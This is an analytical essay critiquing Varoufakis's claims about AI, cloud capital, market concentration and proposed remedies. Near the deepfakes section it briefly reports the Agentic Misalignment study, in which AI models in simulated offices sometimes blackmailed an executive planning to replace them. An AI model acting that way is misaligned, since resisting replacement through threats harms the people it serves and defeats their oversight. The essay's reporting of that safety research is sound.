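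Leam (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, is closer to Varoufakis in complaining that few economists ask what higher productivity will be for. The same post describes Anthropic's economic scenarios, the most extreme of which combines 15.4% annual growth with 12% unemployment. Varoufakis would reasonably ask who would buy the output.

### American figures and Frey's modest forecast

Varoufakis predicts that money value per hour will fall. Official productivity figures do not measure this, because statisticians remove the effect of changing prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Prices also rose, so money value per hour rose by more than 2.1%.

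The wage figures look more favourable to him. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the same quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But he predicts a fall in total wages, and their share can shrink while the total grows. If national income rises from $100 to $105 and labour's share falls from 51% to 49.6%, wages still rise from $51 to about $52. Labour's share had also been declining since about 2000, long before chatbots appeared.

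AI may not explain much of the recent growth in productivity either. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the pattern across industries looks more like an ordinary adjustment in the labour market. Firms had kept extra workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let them go. The Congressional Budget Office nevertheless began including gains from AI in its forecasts in February 2026.

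Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, expects neither a boom nor a collapse. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that the main obstacle is verification. AI can produce large amounts of code and paperwork, but somebody has to be able to vouch for it. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have used traditional legal research to check any text written by AI. Companies that let AI agents move money or change software will need audit trails and clear standards of care, and courts, insurers and regulators develop these much more slowly than AI companies release models.

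Frey and Varoufakis both distinguish completing more tasks from producing more value. Frey thinks the value is mostly delayed until people have good ways to check the work, whereas Varoufakis thinks it will disappear from capitalist firms. Growth of 2.1% a year fits Frey's forecast better, because it is positive but below the nearly 3% that the United States reached for about a decade from the mid-1990s. The problem of checking work may shrink faster in programming and mathematics, where software can do much of the checking automatically.

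### The model of collapse

Varoufakis's argument for a collapse rather than a long slump comes from a small model in the appendix to the ZNetwork essay. He borrowed the approach from Richard Goodwin, an American economist who described the conflict between workers and capitalists in 1967 with equations like those biologists use for predators and prey.

Let p be the profit rate of ordinary firms, which is their profits divided by what they spend on machines and wages. Let r be the rate of cloud rent, which is cloud rents divided by what the platforms spend on cloud capital and wages. A star marks a threshold, and a and b are positive numbers that set the speed of change:

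dp/dt = a(r − r*)

dr/dt = b(p* − p)

Profits therefore rise when cloud rent is above its threshold and fall when it is below. Cloud rent falls when profits are above their threshold and rises when they are below.

Varoufakis gives no numbers, but a simple example with a = b = 1, r* = 0.20 and p* = 0.10 shows how the model behaves. Cloud rent starts at 0.20 and profits start at 0.05.

| Point in the cycle | r | p | What happens next | His phase |
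|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.05 | both rise | 2 |
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.10 | rent falls, profits rise | 3 |
| Halfway | 0.20 | 0.15 | both fall | 4 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 0.10 | rent rises, profits fall | 1 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.05 | the cycle repeats | 2 |

On a graph, the economy moves round a circle with a radius of 0.05, centred on the two thresholds. It never spirals inwards or outwards, because (r − r*)² + (p − p*)² stays constant. The equations alone produce an endless cycle and no collapse.

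Varoufakis's equations also reverse the roles he describes. He calls cloud capital the predator and ordinary capital its prey. Prey should decline when predators are plentiful, but in the equations profits rise when cloud rents are high. Rents fall when profits are high, so mathematically profits are the predator.

He attributes this to capital moving between the two sectors. When cloud rents are high, owners convert productive capital into cloud capital, and the capital left in ordinary firms earns a higher rate of profit. When cloud rents are low, capital moves back and pushes the profit rate down. This is possible, but he also warns that capital cannot move easily into the cloud sector because building a new platform costs so much. He notes that Elon Musk bought Twitter instead of trying to build a rival.

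The equations also leave out the most obvious effect of cloud rent, that it comes out of other firms' profits, which Varoufakis covers in a separate formula. Suppose firms make a surplus of 50 cents for each dollar of wages, and wages are 40% of what they spend on machines and labour. Their profit rate is 0.50 × 0.40, or 20%. If platforms take 10 cents per dollar of wages, the rate drops to 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%. His wording on this point is inconsistent. Just before the equation for profits, he writes that profits fall when cloud rent passes its threshold, and then that they rise.

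The collapse comes from an added assumption that both thresholds fall over time. To support this for p*, he argues that users' unpaid work lets platforms accumulate cloud capital while spending less on wages. He shows that investing more in cloud capital raises the rate of cloud rent only if rents grow faster than the platforms' total spending. If cloud capital makes up 80% of that spending, investing 10% more in it raises the total by 8%, so rents must grow by more than 8%. But this condition doesn't involve ordinary firms' profits, so it cannot show that p*, the threshold for those profits, falls. His summary of the argument also reverses the condition.

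A smaller wage bill would raise the rate of cloud rent if nothing else changed. A platform that collects $20 in rent and spends $80 on cloud capital and $20 on wages has a rate of 20%. If it cuts wages to $10, the rate rises to about 22%.

His argument about r* relies on Marx's theory that firms use more and more machinery per worker, which drives down the profit rate. Economists have disputed the theory for more than a century. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio proved that new methods firms adopt to cut costs will not lower the general rate of profit if real wages stay the same. Even if Marx was right, Varoufakis does not explain why a falling profit rate should lower the threshold for cloud rent.

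Even if the thresholds fell, profits and cloud rents would not both shrink towards zero in the way he describes. Lower thresholds move the centre of the circle without making it smaller. If both thresholds slowly fell to 0.03, profits in the example would still swing by about 0.05 in each direction, between roughly −0.02 and 0.08. Nothing in the model dampens these swings. Varoufakis also concedes that the model cannot be used to predict how long the cycles last or when the collapse would come.

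## Who controls AI, and what he would do about it

Varoufakis expects a few companies to control AI because so few can afford the machines it runs on. He relies on the idea of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. His example is water, since nobody lays competing sets of pipes under the same street. In his February 2026 article, he argues that economies of scale have the same effect in AI. Any company that wants to build serious AI has to use the hyperscalers' computing centres, which gives the hyperscalers "immense influence over the pace, cost, and direction" of the technology.

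### Computing, models and users

Three companies do dominate the market for rented computing. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). But their shares are shifting. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's share in the third quarter was three percentage points lower than a year earlier, while Google's was three points higher. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion, about 27% of a $168 billion market, and that Google's cloud sales grew 103%.

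This market looks more like an oligopoly, which has a few large suppliers, than a natural monopoly. A second computing company mostly adds capacity, whereas a second water company would have to duplicate pipes that already reach every house. Customers are buying the added capacity, since spending rose from $143 billion to $168 billion in one quarter.

Varoufakis's use of these figures also conflicts with his own definitions. In the ZNetwork essay, he cites Synergy's estimate that the three companies hold nearly two-thirds of global capacity as proof that cloud capital is exceptionally concentrated. But by his definition, servers that a company rents out are ordinary capital. His argument about Europe is stronger, because Europe owns almost no computing on this scale. Amazon runs a "European sovereign cloud" through European subsidiaries and managers, but American law can still require the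 company to hand over data it holds there.

AI developers do depend on the hyperscalers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and a week later another $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all agreed to invest in it, and it blamed its recent operating loss mainly on expensive computing contracts. So the hyperscalers strongly affect AI's cost, and probably its pace. There is less evidence that they set its direction. Both developers can make suppliers compete for their business, and no hyperscaler made Anthropic keep advertising out of Claude or OpenAI allow it in ChatGPT. The hyperscalers in turn depend on Nvidia for most of their AI chips.

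Control of the models is much looser. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that raises its prices too far therefore risks losing customers to a model that is nearly as good. However, the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, and a business that downloads a large open model may still have to rent the computers to run it.

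Varoufakis's case is strongest on access to users. He has 1.2 million followers on X and wanted to leave, but he told Equal Times, a labour news site, that he had only 100 followers when he joined the rival network Bluesky and later about 30,000. In a November 2026 interview, *Yanis Varoufakis Medyascope’a konuştu (2)* (Yaşar, 2026), he compared what users lose by leaving to a fence they build around themselves. Google has a similar hold on users because it can put its Gemini assistant in front of the billions of people who already use its search engine and phones, while a start-up with an equally good model has to win them one at a time.

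### State power and techlordism

Marxists usually hold that capitalism separated economic from political power, since a factory owner, unlike a feudal lord, did not also run the courts. Varoufakis adds that economic power later split into industry and finance. He argues in the ZNetwork essay that cloud capital is now reuniting industry, finance and the state under one small class of owners.

He calls the ideology that justifies this "techlordism". In *Palantir and the New Order*, Varoufakis (2026) says it does for technology companies what neoliberalism did for bankers. Neoliberals treated the market as infallible, and techlords treat the algorithm the same way. He says the ideology has to make three takeovers acceptable: machines replacing people in work from medicine to raising children, technology companies moving into tax offices and armies, and the same companies taking over finance.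 In the first part of the November interview, published as *Eski Yunanistan Maliye Bakanı Yanis Varoufakis (1)* (Yaşar, 2026), he said that today's fascism is riding on technofeudalism.

His evidence that anyone holds this ideology is thin. Most of his article on Palantir, which sells data software to armies and public services, is a satirical rewrite of a post by the company. He invented the article's calls for a racial hierarchy and for sending opponents to the gulag, so they show only what he thinks of Palantir.

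Military AI supports his argument better. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to let the American military use its chatbot, Grok, on classified systems, despite official concerns about Grok's security. It adds that Claude is so deeply embedded in government systems that the Trump administration will almost certainly have to concede its dispute over AI contracts.

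State and corporate power have not merged yet. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September and that the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two sides would hardly be fighting in court if they had merged. The American government depends on a handful of suppliers but can still punish one that resists.

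Varoufakis also objects to stablecoins, digital tokens that private companies issue and promise to redeem for a dollar each. He calls them "gruesome forces" and argues that the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, gives technology companies powers that used to belong to central banks. The act doesn't go that far. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for each token, so they cannot create money at will as a central bank can. Large companies outside finance need special approval to issue tokens, and the two biggest issuers, Tether and Circle, are not Big Tech firms. A more serious danger is a panic like the one in March 2023, when Circle's token briefly fell to about 87 cents because part of its reserves was in a bank that had just failed.

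### Whether Claude is conscious

After several conversations with Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that it was conscious even if it didn't know it. Varoufakis (2026) replied in July in *AI and the false consciousness trap*. He accepts that it is becoming impossible to establish that such systems are not conscious, but says this is no reason to conclude that they are. He compares the mistake to taking Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" literally, when genes only behave as if they wanted to spread and don't want anything.

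He is right that failing to disprove a claim does not prove it, but denying the claim takes evidence too. He offers none when he ends by saying he is glad that bots "remain stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that string likely words together without understanding them. His comparison with genes isn't evidence either. He says that nothing happens in either case except tiny physical changes with large effects, but that is also true of a human brain.

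He also argues that the owners of AI assistants benefit when people believe the assistants are conscious. Those people, he says, will welcome an assistant's influence when they might otherwise resent it, and its owner can then sell them more. He connects this with a plan by Javier Milei, Argentina's president, to let AI systems set up companies that could own assets, hire people and donate to political campaigns. Varoufakis thinks the plan's real purpose is to please the systems' human owners. A company with no human behind it would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what it did.

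Yet owners could also lose from the belief that AI is conscious. Varoufakis writes that if bots were conscious, owning them would amount to keeping slaves, and a public that agreed would demand limits on what companies could do with them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 against building AI that seems conscious. If the systems were conscious, their owners would benefit from denying it, because they could go on using the systems without restriction. Knowing who gains from a belief is a reason to examine it carefully, but does not settle whether it is true.

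### Deepfakes and loss of control

Varoufakis has been impersonated in AI-generated videos. A colleague congratulated him on one video talk, and he realised it was fake only because it showed him in his Athens office wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island home. *I’m watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say* (Varoufakis, 2026) describes hundreds of such videos. Google and Meta removed some after a week or more of form-filling, but the videos reappeared under other names and he gave up. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists the case.

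He sees the fakes as the final enclosure, in which people no longer own even their faces. He also finds some hope in them, because viewers who can't tell who is speaking may have to judge what the speaker says. He calls this *isegoria* and says that chatbots wrongly define the Greek word as an equal right to speak, though historians of Athens generally define it that way too. His hope assumes that viewers will keep listening once they stop trusting what they see, but they might just as easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

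Varoufakis concludes that society must take cloud capital into common ownership. But strangers made the videos he objects to, and they could upload them to a publicly owned site too. A law requiring platforms to stop removed videos from reappearing would address his complaint more directly.

*Ya yapay zeka kontrolden çıkarsa?* (Avjîn, 2026) reports a September discussion in which he said that AI adding to the power of people who already have it was a greater danger than machines escaping human control. A chatbot can tell a user which commands might get through a firewall. An AI agent can run the commands itself, but only if engineers have given it permission, and he would ask why they did. He made a similar argument about an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. He said that blaming AI for choosing the target hides the people who built the system and made the final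 decision.

This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't remove the risk. Engineers can give an agent permissions without foreseeing how it will use them. Anthropic's researchers showed this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by giving 16 models from several companies access to email in simulated offices. Without being told to, models from every company sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an executive who planned to replace them. Human owners can therefore lose control of an AI system as well as misuse it.

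Varoufakis is also suspicious when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asks governments to regulate AI. He thinks large companies want rules that keep newcomers out. Strict rules can do that, since big companies can more easily afford to comply, but governments can limit this effect by applying the strictest rules only to the most powerful models.

### From interoperability to public payments

In an August essay on the *Odyssey*, Varoufakis (2026) recalls that Odysseus did not trust his willpower to resist the Sirens, so he had himself tied to the mast. He thinks users need regulation and collective action to bind them in the same way, because nobody can resist an endless feed by self-control.

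Varoufakis starts with a modest remedy, interoperability, which would let people change services without losing their contacts. If he moved to Bluesky, X would have to keep showing his posts to his followers there, much as telephone companies have to let departing customers keep their numbers. For AI assistants, the equivalent would be a right to transfer years of remembered conversation to a rival. That would reduce users' attachment to their assistants, on which his forecast of AI rents depends.

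Varoufakis told Equal Times that China had legislated for interoperability but that the West never would. But the European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services on request, and WhatsApp opened to the first two in late 2025. The act does not yet extend this requirement to posts on social networks.

Next he would repeal laws that add to the platforms' power. He doesn't name any in the February article, but an obvious candidate is the American ban on breaking digital locks, which Doctorow has long campaigned against. The ban can stop a rival from selling a tool that lets people use a device in ways its maker hasn't approved.

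He then proposes a "digital monetary commons", a public system through which people could pay one another without a bank or technology company taking a cut. Brazil's central bank has run one, called Pix, since 2020. It is free for individuals and has more than 150 million users. A public system needs strict privacy rules, or officials could see what everyone buys.

He has less faith in antitrust law, which governments use against monopolies. He accepts that it worked against Standard Oil in 1911, although he wrongly says the company was split into one firm for each state. It was split into 34. He thinks it makes no sense to break up Google and YouTube, but YouTube was a separate company until Google bought it in 2006, so a court could separate them again. Courts can also change a company's conduct without breaking it up. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case banned Google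 from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. That ruling came almost five years after the government brought the case, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

### Social ownership

Varoufakis's last remedy is to take cloud capital away from its present owners. In the *Odyssey* essay, he compares AI models to Achilles' armour, but argues that the public made the models with its writing, clicks and corrections, while a few firms decide who uses them. The public's contribution supports some claim on the proceeds, but it doesn't by itself justify full public ownership, because engineers and investors also contributed, and a tax or a public shareholding could also pay the public its share.

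Varoufakis doesn't want to give each person property rights over their data. In the ZNetwork essay, he quotes Doctorow's objection that many facts have no single owner. A parent's identity is also a fact about the child, and a person who sends their DNA to a testing company also reveals half of each parent's DNA.

Varoufakis proposes giving each worker one share, with one vote, in the company where they work. Nobody else could own shares. Markets would remain, and citizens' juries would judge how well companies served society. He also suggests that cities build their own apps to replace Airbnb and Deliveroo.

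Worker ownership would not remove the rent. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, or roughly $550,000 for each of its 183,000 employees. If the employees owned the company, they would have a strong reason to keep charging advertisers as much as possible. The billions of users who, in his account, help build its cloud capital would get no shares. Only the juries would represent them, and he doesn't say what powers the juries would have.

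Public ownership could also concentrate power in the state. Varoufakis partly addresses this by proposing to hand companies to their workers and cities rather than to a ministry. That could work for a delivery app, but no city could afford to train a leading AI model. A national government would probably have to pay for it and would expect a say in how it behaved. If cloud capital can steer people as effectively as Varoufakis believes, a government that controlled it would be even more dangerous than a company, because governments also have police and armies.

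To win these changes, he proposes an alliance of traditional workers, people managed by algorithms, unpaid users and small firms that depend on platforms. Unions would combine strikes with consumer boycotts and online campaigns. These groups could easily agree on lower commissions and simpler switching between platforms. They would find it harder to agree on ownership, because the owner of a firm with ten employees would be campaigning for a law that left the owner with one share in eleven.

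None of the smaller remedies requires capitalism to have ended. Interoperability, repeal and public payments make sense if platforms can overcharge because leaving them is difficult, which many of his critics accept. Socialists demanded social ownership long before platforms existed, so it doesn't depend on his thesis either. His case for it depends on his belief that governments cannot regulate Big Tech effectively. The slow Google case gives some support to that belief, but WhatsApp's opening to rivals in Europe counts against it.
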